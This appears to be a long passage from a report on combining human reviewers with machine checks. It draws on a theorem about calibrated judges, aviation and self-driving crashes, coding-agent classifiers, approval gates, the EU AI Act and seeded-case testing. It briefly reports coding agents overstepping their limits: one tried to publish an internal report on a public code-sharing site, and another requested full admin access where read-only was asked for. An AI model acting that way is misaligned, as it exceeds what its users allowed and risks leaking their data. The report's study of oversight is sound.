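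Their theorem concerns yes-or-no decisions where the only aim is to be right as often as possible. Two or more judges, human or machine, each give a probability, and each judge is perfectly calibrated. A fixed rule turns those probabilities into a decision, using no other information and no randomness. Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if, in every possible situation, it is at least as accurate as the least accurate judge. They prove that every reliable rule follows the same judge all the time, with one meaningful exception. It may follow another judge who is completely certain, with a probability of exactly 0 or 1. (When the chosen judge gives exactly 50%, the rule may go either way if it always goes the same way, which doesn't affect accuracy.)

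An example with 100 cases shows how a sensible rule can fail. The machine and the person each estimate the chance that a case is harmful as either 90% or 40%.

| Machine's estimate | Person's estimate | Cases | Harmful cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 90% | 45 | 45 |
| 90% | 40% | 5 | 0 |
| 40% | 90% | 5 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 45 | 20 |

The machine and the person are both calibrated. Each assigns a 90% probability of harm to 50 cases, of which 45 are harmful, and a 40% probability to another 50, of which 20 are harmful. If each blocks the first group and clears the second, each is right on 75 of the 100 cases.

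If the more confident of the two decides, the rule blocks every case where either estimate is 90%, because 90% is further from 50% than 40% is. The rule is right on the 45 cases in the first row and the 25 harmless ones in the last, but wrong on all ten where the two disagree. That makes 70 correct decisions, fewer than either the person or the machine gets alone. Averaging the two estimates also gets 70, as does routing if the machine decides the cases where its estimate is 90% and the person decides the rest.

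The rule fails because calibration describes a judge's estimates on average. The machine's 90% is correct over all 50 cases where it gives that estimate, but not over the five where the person's estimate is 40%. Someone with records of how the two judged the same cases would notice that every case they disagree about is harmless. Blocking only where both estimates are 90% would get 80 cases right, more than either gets right alone.

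Peng and colleagues identify two things that can restore a guarantee. The first is independence. A classic result shows that a majority vote of independent jurors, each more likely right than wrong, is more likely to be right than a single juror, but a person and a machine are not necessarily independent. The second is data on how the person's judgements, the machine's judgements and the right answers occur together. Methods such as learning to defer use this kind of data.

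The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every situation, but it doesn't imply that combinations usually fail, and the DeepMind study found a situation where routing worked. The theorem also doesn't apply to rules based on the case itself, or directly to organisations that care more about misses than false alarms. Its main lesson for designers is that they need a record of human and machine decisions on the same cases, even if each side is well calibrated.

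### When people count the same evidence twice

A person who sees the machine's verdict before deciding has to combine it mentally with what they already know. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses correlation neglect, a mistake people can make at this point. They treat the machine's recommendation as independent of their own knowledge, even when both rest on the same evidence.

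One of their examples involves a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. Based on one flag alone, the chance that the patient is ill is 6.5%. If both flag the patient using separate evidence, the chance rises to 83.1%. But if the AI system has only repeated the doctor's reading of the same test, the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who doesn't account for this overlap would estimate 83.1% in both situations.

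Amin and colleagues measure overlap as the share of the AI's information that the person already has. In their model, the effect of AI help on a decision equals the value of the AI's new information minus a penalty for how badly the person uses it. The person is estimating an unknown quantity from many small clues, and adds the AI's estimate to their own as if none of the clues were shared. It follows from their equations that help improves the person's estimate only if

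AI's precision > (2 × overlap − 1) × person's precision.

Precision here means one divided by the variance of the error, and the person's precision includes what everyone knew beforehand. If the overlap is below one half, the right side is negative and help always improves the estimate. If the overlap is 80% and the person's precision is 10, an AI with a precision below 6 makes the person's estimate worse, even though the AI has some new information. When the overlap is very high, it is best for one of them to work alone, the person while the AI is weak and the AI once it is strong.

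This theoretical result assumes a simple kind of evidence and a person who ignores overlap completely, so the formula shouldn't be used to set a threshold in practice. Amin and colleagues cite experiments in which people did neglect correlation, and a study in which AI predictions sometimes made radiologists' diagnoses worse. Their model also gives a reason to distrust agreement in general. A programmer who finds nothing wrong with a code change and sees that an AI reviewer has approved it may feel twice as sure, even though both have missed a problem that isn't visible in the text they reviewed.

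### Giving people information or tools the machine lacks

If people and the machine look at the same evidence, they are likely to miss many of the same cases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The remedy is to give reviewers something the machine doesn't have. For an agent's command, this could be a trial run on a copy of the data, a list of the files the command would delete, or a quick way to ask the colleague whose work it would affect. A trial run can come close to the theorem's one exception, because a reviewer who sees that the command emptied a copy of the database has little need to weigh probabilities.

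Many reviewers start with information the machine lacks. A programmer may know which server customers are using, what a vague request was meant to achieve, or that last night's backup failed. Anthropic's testers had little of this knowledge, so their results may understate what a developer could add on a familiar system. However, this knowledge doesn't help someone who approves prompts without reading them.

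Some of this information would be more useful to the machine. After Apollo Research's attacks, Anthropic improved its classifier mainly by giving it more context, including whether a code repository was public and whether it contained unsaved work. A machine can apply such facts to every action without getting tired. But each fact it receives reduces what people alone can contribute. Amin and colleagues argue that overlap stays roughly constant as an AI system gets better at using the same sources, but can change when it gains access to new ones. Designers should therefore recheck what reviewers can add whenever they connect the machine to a new source.

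Extra information also takes time to read. In the DeepMind study, every display made people slower, and raters who saw only the search results took the longest without becoming significantly more accurate. One fact that the machine couldn't check helps a reviewer more than a long record of everything it did.

None of these studies measured how many more of the machine's misses reviewers catch when they are given information it lacked. The recommendation to give them such information is based on the theory and on the limits of the alternative, which is to show them what the machine has already found. In the DeepMind study, doing that raised people's success on the machine's errors by only 2.5 percentage points.

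## Who decides when the machine and the person disagree?

A reviewer who has information the machine lacks will sometimes reach the opposite conclusion, so an organisation has to settle beforehand whose decision counts. When there are only seconds to act, leaving this unclear can be worse than letting either one decide, as a mid-air collision over southern Germany showed in 2002.

### The Überlingen collision

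On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were flying at about 36,000 feet on paths that crossed near the town of Überlingen. Both had TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and gives the pilots spoken instructions to climb or descend when a collision threatens. The two units coordinate, so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". An air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for keeping the jets apart, but he noticed the danger late. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German account, reconstructs the last minute from flight recorders and radio recordings.

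| Seconds before the collision | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev crew to descend quickly |
| 36 | As he finishes, TCAS tells the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the order to climb, and the pilot in command answers that the controller is guiding them down |
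| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing crew to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing crew reports a TCAS descent by radio, but the controller doesn't notice |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev crew to climb faster |
| 0 | The jets collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board |

The jets collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS. They would probably have missed each other if both crews had followed the same source. The Tupolev had dropped about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, so it would have passed below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level, as the controller intended. If the Tupolev had climbed, as TCAS instructed, the jets would have moved apart.

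TCAS had better information than the controller. It had coordinated the two aircraft's manoeuvres, while the controller didn't know that the Boeing crew had been ordered to descend. TCAS sent nothing to the ground, and he was busy with a third aircraft on another frequency when the crew reported its descent. His radar picture was up to 12 seconds old. He told the Tupolev crew to look for traffic on their right at 36,000 feet, when the Boeing was on their left and already about 400 feet below that altitude.

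TCAS could reverse its advice if a crew flew the wrong way, but only once the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. Its designers set this condition to prevent frequent reversals, which would have damaged pilots' trust. The two jets descended at almost the same altitude, so TCAS never reversed its advice.

### Unclear rules on precedence

The Tupolev crew had no clear rule for this situation. Their manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory, but it also described keeping a lookout and obeying the controller as the most important ways to avoid a collision, and one of its tables listed the climb as a recommendation. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control. ICAO, the UN agency that sets international aviation rules, let pilots use their best judgement and published a clearer note against contrary manoeuvres only in a volume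 of mainly technical specifications. BFU counted these incomplete and partly contradictory rules among the systemic causes of the accident.

Albright writes in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* that American rules already put TCAS ahead of the controller's instructions. He also describes a near miss over Japan in January 2001, when a trainee controller gave one of two airliners an instruction that conflicted with TCAS. The pilots saw each other's planes, which missed by 35 feet with a total of 677 people on board.

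Three months after the Überlingen accident, BFU asked ICAO to require pilots to follow TCAS whatever the controller told them before, during or after its advisory. ICAO has since changed its procedures, and pilots must now follow an advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction. They may depart from an advisory only if following it would endanger the aircraft. Some warnings, such as those of imminent contact with the ground, take priority over TCAS.

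People may not follow even a clear rule under pressure. Squawk7777 (2013), a member of a pilots' forum, posted a summary of a Swiss investigation into a 2011 near-collision close to Bern. One crew followed TCAS, then switched to the controller's instructions, and the aircraft came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally. A forum post is weak evidence for the details, but the sequence closely resembles the conflict that the new rule was meant to settle.

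### The Uber test car

In March 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official American report, describes how engineers had switched off one of the safeguards to avoid a conflict.

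The car was a Volvo with factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking, both of which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and that the brake module had no way to rank commands if both systems tried to brake. With Volvo's features off, avoiding a collision depended on Uber's software and the human operator in the driver's seat.

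Uber's software first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded the record of her movement with each change, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because false alarms might cause violent manoeuvres. The software was supposed to check the hazard during that second while the operator took over, but it did not alert the operator. An alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, when the software also began planning a gradual slowdown. It was not designed to brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

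The operator had been looking down towards her phone for about five of the six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the impact. It also called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which Uber had done too little to counter.

Volvo later simulated how its own system would have responded. It would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. In 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, the braking avoided the collision, and in the other three it reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors. The car was also travelling at about 44 mph, and Volvo's pedestrian detection was designed to work only up to 43 mph.

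Conflicting commands to brake are easier to rank than "climb" and "descend". If one system commands gentle braking and another commands hard braking, the car can brake hard, though it will sometimes stop unnecessarily and risk being hit from behind. In 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, although unnecessary braking may have had nothing to do with them. After the fatal crash, Uber made Volvo's warning and braking systems available during automated driving.

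### Four rules for settling a disagreement

Organisations can choose among four basic rules, or use different rules for different actions.

| Rule | Error it risks | When it suits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The machine may only add a stop | More harmless cases stopped | Stopping is safe and cheap |
| The person may override | Correct blocks lifted | The person has time and better information, and mistakes are reversible |
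| The person may override with a reason or a second approver | Delay, and approvers who copy each other | A serious decision can wait for hours or days |
| Some blocks admit no override | Harm from a wrong block in a case nobody foresaw | The harm is irreversible and good exceptions are rare, or there is no time to judge |

If the machine can stop a case but cannot approve one alone, a case goes ahead only when the machine and the person agree. This is the either-can-stop arrangement, which produces few misses but many false alarms. It requires a safe state in which to wait. Two jets approaching each other at the same altitude have no such state, so a rule for collision avoidance has to name one source that both crews will follow.

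A right to override makes sense when the person knows something relevant that the machine doesn't. In one of Anthropic's examples, an employee asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing data. The agent chose a role with full administrative control over the account, and auto mode caught the mismatch. Only the employee could say for certain which access they had intended. Such disagreements are fairly common, with at least one block in about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto.

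The value of an override depends on how well people tell wrong blocks from right ones. Suppose an agent attempts 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. At auto mode's published error rates (17% misses and 0.4% false alarms), the classifier blocks 83 harmful actions and about 400 harmless ones. A careful user might release 95% of the harmless ones (about 380) and 10% of the harmful ones (about eight). The override is then worthwhile only if a harmful action does less than about 46 times as much harm as blocking a harmless one.

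If users instead approved blocked actions as readily as they approve ordinary prompts, they would release about 388 harmless actions and 72 harmful ones. The override would then be worthwhile only if a harmful action were less than about five times as bad as a wrong block. If a wrong block wastes ten minutes, a mistake that takes an hour to repair is near that limit, and losing a customer database is far beyond it. Real users probably fall between this case and the previous one.

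Requiring a reason or a second approver should reduce careless overrides. If each of two approvers wrongly releases 20% of the harmful cases, and they err independently, both would release only 4%. But if the second approver copies the first half the time, the figure rises to 12%. Hiding the first approver's decision until the second has answered would help, for the same reason that hiding a machine's verdict does. A written reason adds little protection if people can type anything, but it gives engineers a record of where the machine may be wrong.

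A system can also give the person narrower options than a full override. Before the Überlingen accident, German guidance let pilots ignore an advisory if they could see the other aircraft and judged that they didn't need to change course. But they could never do the opposite of what it advised, because the other aircraft might be following a coordinated instruction. Similarly, if a coding agent's classifier blocks the deletion of a folder, the user could be allowed to approve archiving the folder but not deleting it.

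### Hard denials in coding agents

Auto mode's classifier must block an agent from sending secrets to an outside service, even if the user asks for it. Anthropic calls this rule a hard deny, and organisations can add their own. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next.

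A hard denial stops the agent from taking an action, but the user can still run the command personally or leave auto mode. This prevents one careless click from authorising a leak, and having to type the command gives the user another chance to notice what it does. Because the user can still act, a mistaken denial only delays necessary work by a few minutes.

The protection has two limits. The classifier can deny only actions it recognises, so an upload that looks like routine traffic may get through. And a user who leaves auto mode to run one command also loses the classifier's checks on everything that follows, until they switch back. Users tend to bypass checks when it is easy to do so. In Anthropic's figures, 62% of users had at some time turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. An exception that expired after a single command would keep the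 other checks in place.

### Approvals that cover one exact action

An agent can also take a different action from the one a person approved. A reviewer might approve a code change, and the agent might then alter it before merging it. The log would show that the reviewer approved the change, but not which version. In *Guarded Commits*, Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) propose a way to tie each approval to the action, much as a database checks a transaction's conditions before making it permanent.

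In their design, the agent doesn't hold the password or key that an irreversible action requires. Only a separate program, the commit adapter, has it. When a reviewer decides, the system writes the decision to a record that nobody can alter afterwards, together with the evidence on the reviewer's screen. Before acting, the adapter checks four things:

- The steps the agent actually took included the required approval.
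- The approval was made under the same policy, and with the same earlier records in view, as the current run.
- The item about to be published or merged is identical to the one approved, including any edits by the reviewer.
- If the system is reusing an earlier decision or applying an automatic rule, that decision or rule validly covers the present case.

If any check fails, the adapter does not act. The person decides whether the change is acceptable, and the machine checks only whether that approval applies to this exact change. Neither the agent nor the reviewer can override a mismatch, so a small late correction may need a new review. The system can reuse an old decision only when the relevant circumstances match exactly, which limits how much time this can save.

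The evidence so far shows that the design is workable, but not that it prevents harm. Bindschaedler and colleagues built artificial workflows with missing, wrong or incomplete approval steps, and the checking program rejected all the faulty ones. They also reconstructed the necessary records from 271,035 past cases in code review, translation and writing assistance. They did not compare the design with an approval system in use. The design handles one decision-maker at a time, so requiring a second approver would mean extending it. Tools such as Claude Code usually run commands with access to the user's own credentials, which would let an agent bypass the adapter.

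An approval can be careless even if it is perfectly recorded. The design does guarantee that a reviewer's rejection has an effect, which some review systems fail to do. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection but still let the agent proceed, from an effective gate, where a rejection changes what the agent can do next.

### What the EU AI Act requires

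The EU AI Act makes the power to override a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems;
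- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the article also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

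Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a serious risk.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act leaves cars and aircraft mostly to their own safety laws. An ordinary coding agent is not a high-risk system.

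The Act lets people override the system but doesn't specify when they should. The words "appropriate and proportionate" also seem to allow some automated blocks that people can't override, though regulators and courts haven't yet settled to what extent.

Reviewers also need time to use these powers. Naito (2026) argues in *Flow-by-Flow* that review becomes nominal once the cases need more total time than the reviewers have. If that workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the staff delays the problem by only 2.6 years. He therefore recommends limiting how many cases enter review. His model applies to institutions where anyone can submit work, such as patent offices and scientific journals. A hospital with a stable number of patients might keep up by hiring.

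### Does required oversight legitimise faulty systems?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examines 41 such policies and objects to relying on them at all. He argues that people mostly can't do what the policies require, such as spotting an algorithm's errors and overriding only those. A government that promises human oversight can then adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm with a false sense of security, and both the government and the seller can avoid accountability for the harm.

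Much of the evidence on over-reliance supports his premise. For example, the fact-checkers followed the verdicts they were shown even when those verdicts were wrong. Training people to be aware of automation bias, as Article 14 envisages, may not be enough. Naito cites research in which explaining the machine's output often failed to reduce the bias.

Defenders of oversight duties can reply that Article 14 requires effective oversight, so an organisation whose reviewers approve everything is not complying. This reply works only if someone measures what the reviewers catch. Defenders can also point out that people sometimes improve on the machine. In the Google DeepMind study, unaided raters corrected enough doubtful verdicts to raise overall accuracy. Removing the reviewers would also not repair a faulty algorithm.

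Green would require a government agency to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works, with public review and approval before adoption, rather than simply remove the human reviewers. Both sides could accept testing reviewers, and they differ mainly over what to do until there is evidence. Green would wait to deploy the system, while someone who thinks the algorithm is already better than current practice might deploy it and treat the reviewer as an unproven extra safeguard. Green's position is more convincing where people can't easily appeal a decision or undo its effects, because they would be harmed if the safeguard didn't work.

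### Blame for the nearest person

Madeleine Clare Elish's objection is about who gets blamed after a failure. She coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who, as Naito puts it, absorbs responsibility without retaining meaningful control. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's version, the nearest operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers.

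The Zurich controller fits this description in several ways. He was working alone at two workstations while his colleague rested, a practice that management had tolerated for years. He didn't know that maintenance had disabled the visual collision alert on his screen. Another control centre saw the danger about two minutes before the collision, but couldn't reach him because the telephone lines were down. In 2004, a man whose family had died in the crash killed him. The official investigation, by contrast, spread responsibility widely and, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, criticised the controller's employer, Skyguide, most.

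In the Uber case, the NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. That ranking could be an example of what Elish describes, since Uber had chosen to rely on one person to watch a system that rarely needed her. But the operator did have some control. She could have taken over at any moment by braking or steering, and she looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. Elish's argument doesn't excuse her inattention, but it does explain why punishing only the operator would leave the next one in the same position, without a timely alarm or a second braking system.

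A reasonable reply to Elish is to keep a responsible person but, as Jarmak recommends, assign responsibility only for what that person can control. Under American guidance from 2001, which BFU quotes, a crew that doesn't respond to a TCAS advisory effectively takes responsibility for the safety of the flight. That is fair to pilots who can clearly see the other aircraft and have time to judge its path. Neither crew over Überlingen could judge the other's path this way, because it was dark and the jets were closing at about 700 knots.

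## How to test whether the two checks help each other

The dispute over oversight duties would be easier to settle if organisations knew what their reviewers catch, but the figures they usually have don't measure this. As with permission prompts, a careful reviewer and a careless one can have the same approval rate. Agreement between person and machine can also mislead. In one of Jarmak's examples, two graders who pass everything agree 100% of the time but catch nothing. In another, two graders each flag ten items out of 100, but only five are the same. They still agree on 90 items, when chance alone would produce 82 agreements.

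The number of reviewers is no better a guide to capacity. Gan and Gan give the example of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, where submissions rose by 60% between 2024 and 2025 and the number of reviewers more than doubled. But the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviewers' reports and help decide which papers to accept, grew by only 32%, so each handled an average of 14.1 submissions instead of 11.6.

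To find out how many of a classifier's misses people would catch, and whether its verdicts make their judgement worse, an organisation has to test the classifier and people together. The classifier's accuracy on its own test set measures neither, and it is also a weak measure of the classifier alone. Where 1% of cases are harmful, a classifier that passes everything is 99% accurate, and the harmful cases in the set are mostly of kinds that its builders already knew about.

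### Planting cases with known answers

The first step is to define the harm. Gan and Gan recommend specifying the class of error, the deadline for detecting it, and the information reviewers will have at that point. For example, "the agent tries to send a password to an outside address, and someone stops the message before it leaves" is specific enough to test, while "unsafe agent behaviour" is too vague. For reviewers of AI-written research, Gan and Gan suggest errors such as test data that has leaked into the training data, an unsuitable statistical test or a wrong sign.

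Real examples of harm are usually too rare for a test, and nobody knows about the ones that everybody missed. The organisation therefore takes cases that experts have verified as harmless and seeds some of them with an error. It leaves the rest clean so that the test can also count false alarms. The seeded cases only test detection of the kinds of harm planted, so they should include kinds the filter wasn't built to catch. Researchers in AI control already write attacks for their evaluations, and Gan and Gan point out that these could serve as seeded cases.

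Seeded cases should enter at the start of the process, so that they go through the filter first. A case placed directly in the reviewers' queue tests only the reviewers, and it may be one that the filter would never have sent them.

Planted cases should also be rare. A test session full of harmful cases can make reviewers look much better than they are at work, as Evans and colleagues found when they tested radiologists. The researchers hid planted cases in the clinic's ordinary work by giving each one a fictitious name, number and medical history. They kept these cases out of the official records, and told a radiologist that a case was planted only if the radiologist tried to file an abnormal report. They suggest that hospitals could use the method for routine audits.

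The test is slow because planted cases are rare. If one case in 100 is planted, reviewers have to check 10,000 cases to see 100 planted ones. In the mammography study, each radiologist saw only about eight test cases in nine months, which was enough to judge the department but not to compare individual radiologists.

A planted case must also do no damage if everyone misses it. A planted command, for example, should run on a copy of the data or not at all.

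### Scoring each check alone and both together

The organisation then needs three scores on comparable cases.

- **Machine alone:** The test records the filter's output on every seeded and clean case before any person acts.
- **People alone:** A random share of cases goes to reviewers without the filter's selection or verdict. The filter can still run in the background and stop anything harmful that they pass. Reviewers who know about this backup may search less carefully, so their score may understate what they could do alone.
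- **Both together:** The cases go through the ordinary process, and the test counts what gets through at the end.

Using the same cases under all three conditions makes the comparison more precise, because differences in difficulty cancel out. But a reviewer who sees a case twice may remember it. Each condition can have its own reviewers, or the same reviewers can wait some weeks between conditions, as the radiologists in the Stockholm study did.

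Recording false alarms matters as much as recording misses. If a new tool raises detection from 50% to 79% but also raises false alarms from 5% to 20%, d′ stays at about 1.65. Reviewers could have got the same result without the tool by lowering their threshold for flagging.

Jarmak also recommends testing the gate itself. A reviewer rejects a seeded action, and the tester checks that the agent can't carry it out anyway.

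### What each check contributes, in units of d′²

Because the d′² values of independent checks add up in Gan and Gan's model, test results can show how much each check contributes. In their example with the intermediate checker, staff detect 50.0% of errors without it and 91.1% with it, with 5% false alarms both times. The corresponding d′ values are 1.645 and 2.993, and so the checker adds

2.993² − 1.645² = 8.96 − 2.71 = 6.25.

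This 6.25 is how much the checker adds for these particular people. Scoring the checker alone on the same cases measures how much it could add. The first three rows of the table follow from Gan and Gan's example, and the last is a made-up example of a disappointing result.

| Who checks | Errors caught | Clean cases flagged | d′ | d′² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | 50.0% | 5% | 1.645 | 2.71 |
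| Checker alone | 80.4% | 5% | 2.500 | 6.25 |
| People with the checker, using all its evidence | 91.1% | 5% | 2.993 | 8.96 |
| People with the checker, disappointing result | 80.0% | 5% | 2.486 | 6.18 |

In the last row, detection rises from 50% to 80% when people use the checker, but the checker adds only about 3.5 of the 6.25 it could have added. The pair also does no better than the checker alone, so the staff's own skill isn't improving the result. A manager who compared only people with and without the checker would see the improvement and miss both problems.

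A shortfall like this has three possible causes. One is overlap, where people and the checker respond to the same signs, so part of the checker's evidence adds nothing to theirs. Another is deference, where people drop a correct suspicion because the checker found nothing. The third is a coarse output. The sums apply to a checker that reports a graded score, and a plain "pass" or "fail" carries less information. In Meyer and Kuchar's calculation, a person with an alarm-only machine reached a d′ of 2.06, whereas the additive rule would give 2.24.

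The cases the checker missed help show whether the two checks overlap or people are deferring to the checker. If people working alone also miss most of those cases, the checks overlap. If people catch many of them alone but fewer after seeing the checker's verdict, they are deferring. Google DeepMind's fact-checkers deferred in this way when they could see the AI's reasoning and verdicts.

People with the checker can also do better than the sum predicts. This suggests the checker makes expertise more useful, perhaps by pointing experts to something only they can interpret.

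### How many seeded cases a test needs

With 100 seeded errors and 100 clean cases, Gan and Gan find that the standard error for people alone is about 0.25 for d′ and about 0.8 for d′². A measured d′² of 2.71 is therefore compatible with a true value from about 1.1 to 4.3. That is precise enough to show that these staff fall well short of the 8.56 they would need to detect 90% of errors alone, but far too imprecise to reveal one period's loss of skill, which is 0.37 in the example.

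Adding clean cases is often the easier way to improve the test. Using 400 instead of 100 reduces the standard error of d′ from 0.25 to 0.16, because when false alarms are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from counting so few of them.

Detecting a shortfall takes more cases, because the shortfall is calculated from three measurements, each with its own error. By the same approximation, the shortfall of 2.8 in the table's last row would have a standard error of about 2 with 100 seeded and 100 clean cases in each condition, so it could easily be due to chance. With 400 of each, the standard error would fall to about 1, and the same shortfall would be fairly convincing. An organisation that can't plant so many cases can combine results from several teams.

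### Repeating the test

A single test can't show how the checker affects people over time, so the organisation has to repeat it after several months with new cases. If people's unaided score falls, they may be losing skill. If the checker's score falls on cases from current work, it is failing, for instance because the work has changed since its builders tested it. Without the retest, people may not notice the failure, because the checker keeps producing verdicts.

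Other things also change over several months, as they did at the Polish colonoscopy centres. Gan and Gan therefore propose giving a new checker to teams one after another in random order. Researchers could then compare teams that have it with teams still waiting. Each team would also log how much unaided checking it does, so that researchers can tell whether lost practice explains a decline.

### Random audits of cases the filter passed

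Unlike seeded cases, a random audit of passed cases can reveal a kind of harm that nobody thought of, as long as the harm is common enough to turn up in the sample.

If a share p of the passed cases is harmful, the chance that n randomly chosen cases are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1% and n at 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if people audit 300 cases and find no harm, they can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of the passed cases are harmful. In general, if they find no harm in n cases, the 95% upper bound on the harmful share is about 3/n. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless cases, and lowering it to 0.01% takes about 30,000.

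A bound of 1% is weak when harm is rare. In the running example, 100 of the 10,000 cases are harmful, and the filter passes 9,415 cases, including ten harmful ones. An audit of 300 passed cases would find none of the ten about 73% of the time. But 1% of 9,415 is 94, so that result can't rule out that the filter missed nearly all of the 100 harmful cases.

These figures also assume that the auditor recognises every harmful case. If the auditor catches only 80% of them, the bound after 300 clean cases rises from 1% to 1.25%. Adding known harmful cases to the audit would measure how many the auditor misses.

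An organisation can learn more from an audit by sampling some kinds of case more heavily. In another of Jarmak's examples, a natural sample of 100 items contains only two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. With 40 defects in the sample, one miss changes it by 2.5 points. The organisation must then weight each group by its real frequency before estimating anything about all cases.

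Sampling more heavily near the filter's threshold helps least with finding harmful cases that the filter scored low. Suppose auditors check 200 of the 500 highest-scoring passed cases and find four harmful ones, which suggests that about ten of the 500 are harmful. If they also check 200 of the other 8,915 and find none, as many as 1.5% of those, or about 130, could still be harmful. For rare harms that the filter scores low, seeded cases are usually the only practical test.

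### Planted images in airport screening

Many airports have long used seeded cases by projecting false weapons into the X-rays of passengers' bags, a method called threat image projection. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) reports that screeners get a message each time they detect a false weapon, fail to report one in time, or raise an alarm when none was projected.

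The largest published analysis is *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. It covers 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at one European airport over four years. The images appeared in 2.9% of bags. In the European Union, a screener who detects too few planted images has to take extra training, so it matters whether the scores are fair to individuals.

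Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners. A common minimum is 0.7, and researchers recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for someone. Reaching 0.7 took 93 plants per screener in the first half-year and 189 in the last. Reaching 0.8 in the last half-year took 324, and four-fifths of the screeners had seen fewer than that. The scores had become less informative because average detection had risen to around 90% or more, which left little room for screeners to differ. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when average detection approaches 90%.

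They also compared the scores with the results of covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of the items. The odds of finding one were nearly 50% higher for a screener whose score on planted images was one standard deviation higher. But screeners detected a larger share of planted images than of real items. Planted images are therefore better for comparing screeners, or one year with another, than for estimating how many weapons get through.

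The airport's data had no usable false-alarm rate, because screeners also reject bags for ordinary reasons such as large bottles of liquid. Some of the rise in detection over the four years could therefore be due to screeners raising alarms more readily.

American experience with these tests has been mixed. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that airports had submitted incomplete data on planted images every year from 2009 to 2014. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, later concluded that the images keep officers vigilant but are of little use for designing training, because the system inserts them at random. In 2015 the TSA also found that results from one of its covert testing programmes had probably overstated how well officers perform, and it hired a contractor to validate the tests independently.

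### Whether staff learn to spot the plants

Seeded cases stop measuring how well people detect harm if people recognise them as plants. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images from one airport, and the screeners judged 34% unrealistic. Some showed a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and others showed a threat lying where no attacker would leave it. Riz à Porta and colleagues found such problems in 65% of images where the software had put the threat among loose items in a tray, but in only 8% of those where the threat was inside a bag.

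The effect on detection seems to be small. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 other screeners searched the same 600 images, mixed with harmless ones. They found threats more easily when the threats lay at an odd angle to everything around them, but not when the threats seemed to pass through other objects. Without the odd angles, the airport's miss rate on planted threats would be about 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

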